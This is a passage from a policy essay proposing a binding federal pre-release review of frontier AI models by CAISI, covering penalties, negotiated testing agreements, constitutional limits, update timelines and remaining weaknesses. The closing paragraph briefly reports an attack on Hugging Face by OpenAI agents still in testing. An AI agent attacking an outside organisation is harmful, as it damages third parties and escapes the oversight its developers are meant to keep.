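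The penalty must exceed what a company would gain by ignoring the law. Suppose Alder skips the review, launches 30 days early and earns $5 million a day, or $150 million in total. At $250,000 a day, the fine for one violation would be only $7.5 million, so Alder would still gain by breaking the law. The statute therefore takes all the revenue a model earns before its review is finished, and adds a fine of up to 3% of the company's turnover.

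A published agreement sets the tests. CAISI negotiates it with developers, independent researchers and people who would suffer from an attack, such as hospital administrators, and reviews it every six months. Nobody has a veto, and if the parties can't agree by a set date, CAISI's own draft applies. A developer may use a different test if it can show that the test is at least as good. The exact test questions and classified thresholds stay secret, but the congressional intelligence committees can see them.

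CAISI must approve the final text, because the Constitution limits how far Congress can let private companies make binding law. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a private body's role in running a telephone subsidy partly because the agency kept control. The tests would also count as rules if developers had to undergo them, so the statute replaces the ordinary rulemaking procedure with 14 days of public comment and exempts the tests from White House review.

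Suppose scientists publish a better test for biological risk on 1 February 2028. CAISI proposes adding it on 8 February, takes comments until 22 February and approves it on 7 March. Every model submitted from 21 March has to take the test. The change would take seven weeks from the test's publication, compared with at least 240 days for an ordinary rule. Companies would release about three frontier models in those seven weeks.

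| Weakness | What the design changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can refuse or leave | Every large developer has the same duty | New leaders could decline to enforce it |
| The terms are secret | Drafts, comments and the final agreement are public | Outsiders can't see the exact tests |
| Rules are slow to change | A new test takes weeks | Only Congress can change the window or the penalties |
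| Officials can delay a model indefinitely | Every delay has an end date | A hold near an election could still be political |
| Industry can dominate the drafting | Other groups have seats, and CAISI decides | Developers still know the most about their models |

The last of these would be hard to fix. Cofone (2026) warns in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that providers increasingly set the standards for judging their own systems. A hospital administrator taking part in the talks may not notice that a proposed test is easy to pass. Funding independent researchers and giving them old models to try the tests on would help. CAISI would also need many more staff, and fees from developers could pay for them, as they do in drug review.

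Congress would still have to pass the statute, and a president who dislikes regulation could veto it. A state could copy most of the design, but it would lack the classified knowledge that makes federal testing valuable. Even if the design became law, many Americans might not trust the result. The Federation of American Scientists cites a Pew survey in which 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. The Federation uses the figure to question soft law, but people who doubt the government's competence have as much reason to doubt a binding review.

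The design also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were still in testing. Congress could extend the duty to models that a company uses internally, or at least to those it lets act on their own. That would add a lot of work. If each released model had three earlier versions that needed a review, two submissions a month would become eight, and CAISI would be reviewing an average of eight models at once.
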